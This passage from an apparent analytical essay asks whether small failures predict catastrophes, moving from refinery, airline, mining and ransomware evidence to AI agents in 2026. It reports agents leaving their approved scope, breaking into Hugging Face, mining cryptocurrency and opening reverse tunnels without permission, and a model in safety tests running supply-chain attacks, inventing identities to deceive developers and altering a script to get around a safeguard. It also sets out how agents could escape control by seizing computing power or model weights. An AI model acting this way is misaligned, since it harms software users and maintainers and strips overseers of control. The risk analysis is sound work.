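An injury rate hides this because it divides the number of injuries by the hours worked, so a cut that needs stitches counts the same as a death. The deaths of three workers at Texas City in 2004 would barely change such a rate, and an overfilled tower that hurts nobody doesn't change it at all. Yet the Board found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high liquid levels. The refinery never investigated them as near misses. The drum had also released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004.

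Texas City had plenty of small failures that pointed to the explosion, but its managers watched a number that didn't include them. On the Board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute later published a standard that arranges process-safety events in a separate pyramid. Large leaks are at the top, followed by smaller leaks, then times when a safety system had to act, and finally lapses in maintenance and operating discipline. This pyramid has the same shape as Heinrich's, but every layer concerns the loss of control over a dangerous process.

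### What airlines' near misses predicted

Airlines keep good records of both small and fatal events, which allows a more direct test. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang ran one in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They measured an airline's death risk as a passenger's chance of dying on one of its flights chosen at random. To calculate this, they added up the share of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights. A crash that killed everyone aboard counted as 1, and one that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2.

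They then compared this risk with the rate of non-fatal events at major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. A positive correlation would mean that airlines with more small failures were also more deadly. All four were negative:

| Non-fatal events in the count | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
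| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Barnett (1997) had already pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?* that the indicator in these results got worse as the minor events dropped out, although one would expect it to improve.

The test is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems. Barnett and Wang report no significance test for these correlations, and only a handful of airlines were large enough to include. With ten airlines, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about a third of the time. They also found that the differences in death risk between the older national airlines from 1987 to 1996 could plausibly be luck. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade and about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the differences in death risk are mostly noise, no indicator could predict them well. The study shows that passengers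 can't use an airline's incident count to judge its death risk, but it doesn't show that incidents and crashes are unrelated.

Learning complicates any such comparison, because an airline that fixes the problems its near misses reveal can have many near misses and few crashes. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested whether airlines learn this way. Their data, according to Newswise, covered 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines couldn't produce the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

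Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) explains that airlines learned from a near miss if it fell into a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents. As an example of airlines failing to learn, it gives Southwest Flight 1455, whose crew made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. The plane overran a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

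Even a clear near miss can be hard to interpret. One month of radar data from four airports contained no collisions between taxiing aircraft, but some pairs came within three seconds of one:

| Airport | Close encounters | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

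Atlanta had the most close encounters, and Memphis had by far the highest rate. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's figures mean that a collision is more likely there or that its controllers are better at safely keeping aircraft close together, but this can't be determined from the counts.

### What confidential reporting has achieved

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way to warn TWA's.

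The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential accounts of what went wrong, and analysts remove the names and pass warnings to those who can act on them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and attributes much of the trust in it to NASA, which runs the system but doesn't regulate airlines. Reporters also get some protection from penalties.

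The system has produced warnings that regulators would otherwise have missed, but its effect on deaths is hard to isolate because flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better engines and instruments that warn of high ground. The strongest argument for the system is still the kind of case that led to its creation, in which one crew survives a mistake and another crew later dies making the same one.

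Reports also do no good if nobody acts on the pattern in them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, a blog post from a company that sells accident analysis, argues that years of near misses had foreshadowed the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board did find 15,214 encounters in just over three years in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, including 85 in which they were much closer. But this airport was chosen as an example only after the crash, and the total was less informative than the fact that a helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below the approach to one runway, where the two aircraft collided.

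### The shared causal path

These results fit together if a small failure predicts a large one only when the two share a causal path, meaning that the small failure completes some of the steps that lead to the large one. A little algebra shows why the total count then says so little. Suppose a site has several types of small failure. Type 1 happens n₁ times a year, and each time there is a chance q₁ that it develops into a serious accident, and so on for the other types. The expected number of serious accidents a year is

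n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + r

where r stands for serious accidents that no recorded type of small failure precedes. A fixed ratio requires the mix of types to stay the same, and each q as well, with r either negligible or moving in step.

A hypothetical refinery has 950 slips and 50 overfilled tanks a year. In this example, a slip leads to a serious accident once in 100,000 times, an overfill does so once in 100, and r is zero.

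| Situation | Slips | Overfills | All small failures | Expected serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Half the slips | 475 | 50 | 525 | 0.50 |
| Half the overfills | 950 | 25 | 975 | 0.26 |
| Half the slips, twice the overfills | 475 | 100 | 575 | 1.00 |

Halving the slips nearly halves the count but leaves the expected number of serious accidents almost unchanged, whereas halving the overfills nearly halves the expected number of serious accidents and barely changes the count. In the last row, the count falls by over 40 per cent while the expected number of serious accidents almost doubles. An injury rate can mislead a refinery in roughly this way.

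The best evidence for the condition comes from mining. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Taken separately, every type of incident did. But large mines have more incidents of every type, including deaths, so they then adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident. Each permanently disabling injury still raised the odds of a death the following year by 37 per cent. Injuries that caused lost working days and lesser injuries that needed medical treatment no longer predicted deaths, although there were nearly 150,000 of them in total.

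Events that injured nobody still predicted deaths. Each one raised the odds of a death by about 2 per cent, so ten would raise them by some 22 per cent. The law requires mines to report such events only if they belong to a short list that includes underground fires, gas explosions, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which can kill miners. A roof fall in an empty tunnel was therefore a better predictor of deaths than a sprained wrist, even though an injury count would include only the sprain.

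Yorio and Moore take their results as support for some form of Heinrich's triangle, whose shape depends on how one sorts the incidents. Manuele is more critical of Heinrich but allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high energy source is present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contacts. In those accidents, a few centimetres can separate a minor event from a fatal one.

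Heinrich's defenders have a better argument than the ratio. Small and large accidents may have different immediate causes and still come from the same bad management, such as cuts to maintenance. Manuele's own view that most accidents originate in management's decisions partly supports this. But shared management connects small and large accidents less closely than a shared physical path would, and Texas City shows that managers can look after one kind of safety and neglect the other. The formula's last term is another reason for caution. Manuele says that many of the serious accidents he has studied were unique, with few similar events on record beforehand, so a lack of small warnings doesn't rule out a large accident.

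### Three kinds of AI failure

Applying the condition to AI means asking which serious accident each kind of failure could precede:

| Small failure | Serious accident it could precede | Steps they share | Steps still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Somebody takes a dangerous dose of a medicine | A confident error that the user believes | The subject is dangerous and nobody checks |
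| An agent deletes a company's database | A hospital loses data it needs to treat patients | Permission to destroy live data, and no check that stops it | Somebody's health depends on the data, and staff can't restore it in time |
| An agent knowingly leaves its approved scope | People can't stop a group of agents before they do grave damage | The agent recognises a limit and carries on, and a barrier fails | The agents can do grave damage, and the remaining barriers fail too |

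Most wrong answers are like slips. A mistake about a film's date is very unlikely to injure anyone, while a mistake about a dose could injure a user who trusts it, but neither is much evidence of whether an agent will respect a limit. Chatbots answer so many questions that their errors would make up most of any combined count of AI failures. A developer could therefore report a large improvement after halving its wrong answers, even if its agents went outside their scope twice as often.

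The 2025 database deletion is more like an overfilled tank, because the same permission and the same missing check could destroy a hospital's records. The two cases would differ mostly in who owned the data. A separate test database, the repair that worked in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, would therefore also protect a hospital's records from the same mistake.

An agent that knowingly goes outside its scope takes a step that most accounts of loss of control require. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did this. An agent that does the same damage while sincerely believing it is in a simulation has not taken this step, because it is mistaken about where it is. The two cases therefore belong in separate categories, but an incident register that records only effects would put them together.

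This third row is also the least certain. After the Texas City explosion, investigators could trace which earlier events had led toward it. No catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so the path in the table is a hypothesis based on argument and experiments. The airlines in the study by Madsen and colleagues learned from near misses of types known to have caused accidents. If AI companies learn the same way, they may not learn enough from agents' break-outs, which have not yet caused a serious accident.

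### More reports or more failures

Even a count restricted to one path can rise because people report more. According to Barnett and Wang, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at major American airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. Better reporting may explain some of the rise. A 1987 article on the effects of airline deregulation, in the policy magazine Regulation, gave tentative evidence of more reported near misses, but it was unclear whether near misses had become more common or were only reported more often.

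Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents leave their scope 1,000 times in one year and the company detects a fifth of the cases. The next year the true number falls to 500, but the company improves its monitoring and detects three-fifths of them. Its count rises from 200 to 300 even though the behaviour has become half as common.

Aviation has nearly solved this problem for some events. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. With so few collisions unreported, a large increase in reports would have to come mainly from more collisions. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI agents. Many of the 2026 cases came out only after the Hugging Face intrusion prompted developers to search their logs, so the run of disclosures that summer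 is poor evidence that agents were getting worse. To find out whether they were, a developer would have to run successive models through the same test, with the same monitoring, and compare how often each one exceeded its scope.

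## What cyber incidents indicate when nobody is physically hurt

BP's injury rate misled its managers because it barely reflected the failures that led to the Texas City explosion. Injury counts are an even poorer measure of cyberattacks, because victims usually lose money, data and working time first. Any injuries come later and indirectly, for instance when doctors can't open a patient's records. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were intrusions into computers, so older cyberattacks help show what a record without injuries can leave out.

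### Large losses without an injury

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable, through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk, which wasn't the target, had to reinstall some 45,000 computers. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the total cost at $11.9 billion, adjusted for inflation. Nobody reported a death or bodily injury as a direct result, so a ranking by number of injuries would place NotPetya below an accident that hurt one person.

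The damage was so widespread because many companies depended on the same software. Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) expect a similar problem with agents that share an underlying AI model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they argue that running more of these agents doesn't spread the risk, because one fault can affect all of them.

When many companies depend on the same program, the record can show no failures for years even though the risk is real. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail every year, and everyone knows the risk is real. If all 1,000 depend on one program that fails on average once a century, the average is still ten company failures a year, but they all happen at once, and there is about a 90 per cent chance of a decade without any. Nagaraj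 and Lee similarly warn that past cyber events are a biased guide to extreme losses because the record under-represents system-wide failures. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular estimate of the risk.

### Deaths that only statistics reveal

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. When criminals use it against a hospital, staff may lose access to patient records, scans and drug-dispensing systems. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 such attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

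The researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. These patients tend to be sicker than those who had gone home earlier, so a direct comparison would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at unattacked hospitals in the same state and attributed only the excess to the attack. The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. When they compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later, the rise was 36 per cent. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives 34 to 38 per cent.

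Doctors could not have seen this effect while treating patients. In a hospital with 200 such patients, about seven would normally die. An increase of one percentage point would add two deaths, which is well within ordinary variation, and nobody could tell which two were the additional ones. According to SecureWorld (2024), the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The final version of the study appeared in 2026, five years after the last attack it covers.

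Deaths rose more, by 36 to 55 per cent, in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the extra deaths. But McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may be too small to detect over the longer period. Death rates also didn't rise at the neighbouring hospitals that took in most of the displaced patients.

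WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world on 12 May 2017, seems at first to contradict these results. It infected 34 of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at these trusts fell by about 6 per cent that week and that the trusts cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The study found no difference in mortality.

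However, Ghafur and colleagues counted only deaths in emergency departments. Trusts averaged about 0.3 such deaths a day, and the study's margin of error was about 0.1 in either direction, so the data don't rule out a rise of around a third, roughly the size of the American effect. The count also left out patients on the wards and anyone harmed by a delay, including at least 139 people with possible cancer whose urgent appointments were cancelled. The researchers themselves call mortality a crude measure of harm.

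Another study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find that English hospitals affected by WannaCry had higher mortality in 2017, by about 7 points on a standard index. This is weak evidence that the attack killed people. On such an index, 100 usually means the expected number of deaths. If it does here, one week of disruption would have had to more than quadruple that week's deaths to add 7 points to the year's figure. Hospitals with outdated computers probably also differed from the others in other ways, which could explain the higher mortality.

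Ransomware has probably killed hospital patients, though the number is uncertain. There are no reports that the AI agents of 2026 shut down a hospital, so they are unlikely to have caused hidden deaths on that scale. But the hospital studies show that "no reported injuries" after a cyberattack can mean that nobody has yet done the statistical analysis.

### Why small losses reveal little about the largest

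Even a perfect count of the harm so far would leave open how bad the next incident could be. The answer depends on the shape of the distribution of losses. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large events make up most of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If X is the loss from one event, the chance that it exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for losses of at least one unit

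A smaller α makes very large losses more common. With α = 1, half of all events exceed 2 units, one in ten exceeds 10, and one in a thousand exceeds 1,000. Someone who observes 60 events has a 94 per cent chance of seeing no loss above 1,000 units, because 0.999⁶⁰ is about 0.94.

Now take a thin-tailed distribution that is almost identical for small losses:

P(X > x) = x^(−1) × e^(−(x − 1)/100)

The second factor is close to 1 for small losses and shrinks rapidly above 100 units. The table gives the expected number of events above each size.

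| Loss above | Pareto, 60 events | Thin tail, 60 events | Pareto, a million events | Thin tail, a million events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 30 | 29.7 | 500,000 | 495,000 |
| 10 units | 6 | 5.5 | 100,000 | 91,400 |
| 100 units | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 units | 0.06 | 0.000003 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The first 60 events look much the same under the Pareto distribution and the thin-tailed one, but over a million events the Pareto distribution produces about a thousand losses above 1,000 units and the thin-tailed one probably produces none. The chance that 60 events all stay below 100 units is 55 per cent under the Pareto distribution and 80 per cent under the thin-tailed one, so such a run is only weak evidence for the thin tail, favouring it by about 1.5 to 1.

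The average loss is no better a guide. With α = 1, losses between 10 and 100 units are ten times rarer than those between 1 and 10 but also ten times larger, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold step adds that amount again, so the average grows without limit. Real losses can't exceed the size of the economy, so the pattern must end at some size of loss, but a record of small events doesn't show where.

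Several studies suggest that cyber losses have tails about this heavy. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,792 financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents below 1 across most incident types and industries. Half of the malicious data breaches cost less than about $530,000, while the average cost was nearly $25 million. The sample is less than 3 per cent of the events in the database, because most had no usable loss figure. Companies and courts may be more likely to publish large losses than small ones, which would distort the results.

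Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that had each hit at least two organisations. They used the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, as a proxy for cost. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.74 fitted the data, which means that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. Extrapolating from this fit, they expect a loss of $200 billion about once every 206 years.

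That estimate is extremely uncertain. Its standard deviation is 621 years, three times the estimate, and the event is a hundred times larger than anything in the data. A lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fitted about equally well. Henderson and colleagues still find the result reassuring, because natural disasters have caused losses of that size more often and insurers have survived them.

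These studies cover human attackers and ordinary faults, and nobody has shown that losses from AI agents follow the same distribution. Most incidents in Bouke's audit have no damage estimate. If the distribution is similar, we should expect small losses like those of 2026 whether or not a very large loss is possible. A heavy tail also doesn't make a catastrophe likely, because in the Pareto example 999 out of 1,000 events cause losses below 1,000 units.

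### Two paths from an intrusion to wider harm

The agents' actions provide information that the size of the loss can't. An intrusion by an AI agent may indicate that AI can carry out large attacks, or that people are closer to losing control of it, and these dangers need different evidence. A perfectly obedient agent would still be dangerous if criminals could direct it to attack a power company. An agent could also escape its operators' control without much skill, for example by using very simple methods to stay on a server after they had tried to remove it.

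Cyber incidents give fairly direct evidence of AI's capability to attack. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, places OpenAI's agents at the highest level of the company's own autonomy scale because they carried out an attack from beginning to end. The agents used stolen passwords and keys as well as zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Most of their recorded actions were part of failed attempts, but agents don't tire, and they needed only a few successes.

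A large destructive attack would require more. NotPetya spread by itself and disabled the machines it reached, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were looking for information and did no comparable damage. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached victims more as NotPetya did, through software that people installed in good faith. Mythos 5 therefore completed one step that a large attack would need, but the incident did not show that an agent could complete the rest.

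People could lose control of an AI agent if it obtained a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't switch that copy off. An agent could also take over computing power and use it to keep running or to start more agents. In either case, people would lose control only if the agent kept its access after they tried to take it back.

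Stuart Russell thinks part of this has already happened. According to Hindustan Times, he told a conference in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim, that agents had administrator rights over one research cluster until the company shut them down. That is still a step on the path, because the agents' operators hadn't given them control of those computers.

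In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The agents had also tried to open reverse tunnels, connections that let an outside computer reach a machine behind a firewall. Mining could in principle pay for more computing power, but the report doesn't show that the agents planned this.

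There is much less evidence about stolen weights. Public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion don't list an advanced model's weights among what the agents took. An agent that can steal private code might also be able to steal weights, but developers may protect weights better than code, and the agent would still need somewhere to run them.

Russell's warning that loss of control could also occur in financial markets is still a forecast, since no agent is known to have traded there on stolen information. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them, which shows concern but doesn't make the event more likely. Nagaraj and Lee describe a mechanism that wouldn't require theft. If many banks' agents rely on the same model and respond to one another, a single fault could make them all act wrongly together. This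 differs from one agent escaping its operators, but either could disrupt a market before anyone was hurt.

### The cyber catastrophes that didn't happen

Sceptics have heard similar warnings for decades, and none of the attacks they were warned about has happened. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and the US defence secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a single attack cost up to $121.4 billion, more than Hurricane Katrina, as Fortune (2017) reported.

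Recorded losses strengthen the sceptics' case. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events over about 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Henderson and colleagues note that 82 per cent of the total loss dates from 1998 to 2004, although the world now depends far more on computers. The US government called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, yet it cost less than the average event on an earlier version of Johansmeyer's list. Johansmeyer also argues in *Lights Out* (2025) that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have so far been milder and easier to repair than people feared.

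One reason is that defenders react. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it hadn't yet infected switched off their computers by hand. On the evening of the day WannaCry struck, a researcher found a way to stop it. Henderson and colleagues compare this with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which models that left out changes in people's behaviour overestimated infections. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that hostile states hold back because they fear retaliation. Sceptics can also point out that the agents of 2026 relied mostly on familiar techniques, which Recorded Future confirms.

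Anyone who predicted a cyber catastrophe by now was wrong, and a new prediction needs better support than the old ones had. But Lloyd's described what an extreme attack could cost and did not predict that one would happen within a few years. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution of losses. If a $200 billion event happens once in 206 years on average, there is an 87 per cent chance of going 28 years without one.

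The argument from retaliation is weaker for AI agents. A government can deter another government with threats, but an agent trying to pass a test has no country to protect. It may also cause damage that no attacker wanted, as NotPetya did when it spread far beyond Ukraine. Later hospital research makes CSIS's claim that nobody has ever died from a cyberattack look doubtful.

Defenders have succeeded in the past partly because they had time and luck. Ghafur and colleagues call it fortuitous that someone stopped WannaCry on the first day. Recorded Future expects agents to find and exploit weaknesses much faster than people, so defenders will need automated responses of their own. They may well get them, so AI could reduce losses as well as increase them. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 which effect will be larger.

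An attack's use of familiar techniques is only limited reassurance, because known techniques can still do harm. WannaCry exploited a fault that Microsoft had already fixed, but none of the affected NHS organisations had followed official advice to install the update.

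## Whether the evidence carries over to more capable systems

Anyone who forecasts from the incidents of 2026 assumes that later AI systems will resemble the ones involved in those incidents. But developers replace their models within months, give the new ones more to do and change the safeguards around them, so the incident record may understate or overstate the danger of the next system.

### What has to stay the same

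Bouke's formula for out-of-scope effects, a × b, needs one more factor to cover harm:

expected harm per step = a × b × h

As before, a is the probability of an attempt, b is the probability that an attempt takes effect, and h is the average harm when it does. The record carries over to more capable systems if all three stay about the same, or if somebody can measure how they have changed.

Suppose a new model attempts out-of-scope actions half as often as the old one, but each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, and each success does five times the damage because operators have let the model make payments. Expected harm rises fivefold, although a test that counted only attempts would show an improvement. Now suppose the new model makes a quarter as many attempts, better barriers stop nine in ten of those that would previously have succeeded, and the damage per success stays the same.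 Expected harm falls to a fortieth of its previous level.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) expect AI to become more capable, and expect economic and strategic pressure to push it into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. Permissions can change suddenly, so a model's good record may stop applying even if the model hasn't changed. Safeguards change too. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the restrictions OpenAI added for GPT-6 Astra, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools.

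### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

A supply-chain attack plants hostile code in software that other people install, as Mythos 5 did with its malicious package. AISI, the UK institute whose own tests went wrong in July, later examined whether newer OpenAI models are more prone to such attacks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which an agent has to break into a specified target. The agent usually starts with a summary of its earlier attempts, all of which failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate the computers, websites and software maintainers, so the agent can't reach anything real. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks in its products.

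AISI counted a run as a full attack if the agent tried to get hostile code into an outside project, even if the simulated maintainer rejected it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports full attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. While attempting these attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

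The researchers chose ten of the scenarios because Astra misbehaved most in them during early testing, which could exaggerate the gap between it and the other models. The effect is probably small. If the 29.2 per cent covers five runs of all 100 scenarios, Astra's rate in the other 90 was still about 27 per cent. AISI disabled the filters throughout, so that doesn't explain the gap, but it means the rates don't describe the products people use.

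The final rates alone don't show whether Astra was more willing to attack or better at it. Many runs ended when the agent failed to open a fake account, often because it couldn't solve a CAPTCHA. Suppose both models set out to attack in 40 per cent of runs, but Sol gets past the obstacles 16 per cent of the time and Astra 73 per cent. That difference alone would produce rates of about 6 and 29 per cent. A tendency that looks fairly harmless in a weak model can therefore do more damage in a stronger one, even if the stronger model is no more inclined to break rules.

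In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is good evidence that people can reduce the behaviour with little effort by giving clearer instructions, though 8 per cent is still a high rate for something an instruction plainly forbids.

AISI could design this test because earlier agents had already attacked real software projects. According to Help Net Security, the institute considers it an urgent and open problem to spot failures that no previous model has shown. Testers can use the 2026 record to decide which failures to look for in the next model, but it is much less help in finding new ones.

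### Networks that the previous model could not break into

AI systems' ability to do harm has grown more clearly than their willingness to do it. In the spring, AISI was using The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defences that takes 32 steps to break into. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) introduces a harder network, Zero Energy, whose builders deliberately left no way in.

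Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

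The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intrusion. One of the standard Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers an earlier test on different targets, found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of them but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

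Tests run with safeguards disabled will become more realistic as similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap persists, better safeguards on a developer's newest model will protect people from its abilities only until open-weight models catch up several months later.

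### Better behaviour in ordinary work

Newer models do often behave better, and the same pair of OpenAI models is the best example. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags were independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, in one case Astra altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system, and it drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

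In other tests, behaviour did not get steadily worse from one model to the next. AISI measured how often five models cheated on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest of the five. In Anthropic's reconstructions of its own incidents, two newer models did serious harm much less often than Mythos 5.

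Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. These results can both be right, because how readily a model breaks rules depends on its situation. OpenAI tested the models on ordinary coding work, whereas AISI gave agents a problem they had repeatedly failed to solve and left a forbidden workaround available.

A combined count would hide this difference. In an invented mix of a million tasks, with 100 like AISI's scenarios and the rest like OpenAI's, the rates from each test imply about 1,346 serious flags and 6 supply-chain attacks for Sol, and about 627 flags and 29 attacks for Astra. Astra's total would be about half of Sol's, but its attacks, which could do far more damage, would be almost five times as common. Whether Astra is safer in practice therefore depends on how often users put it in situations like AISI's and on how well OpenAI's filters work there.

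### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

The same divergence may be appearing across the industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare an index of AI incidents with an index of use. Incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, while the worst incidents appear to be getting worse. To illustrate the increase in severity, they contrast a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. They attribute this increase to abilities growing faster than reliability.

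Neither trend is as reliable as an aviation accident rate. The ratio can fall because people use AI for more trivial things, or because a smaller share of incidents becomes public. The report's appendix discusses biases in both indices. The lawsuits also concern chatbots rather than agents.

The authors also have an interest in the answer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, though others come from universities and AI developers. A falling incident rate suggests that insurers could afford to offer cover, and rising losses suggest that customers need it. This is a reason to examine the indices closely, but it doesn't make either trend false.

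More use could produce both trends even if no system became more dangerous. Suppose incidents per use halve while use grows twentyfold, so incidents rise from 100 to 1,000. If losses follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with α = 1, the median largest loss rises from about 145 units to about 1,440. Growth in the largest loss is therefore poor evidence that stronger models fail more severely. Someone still bears that loss, though, and a developer that reports only its incident rate leaves it out.

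### The treacherous turn

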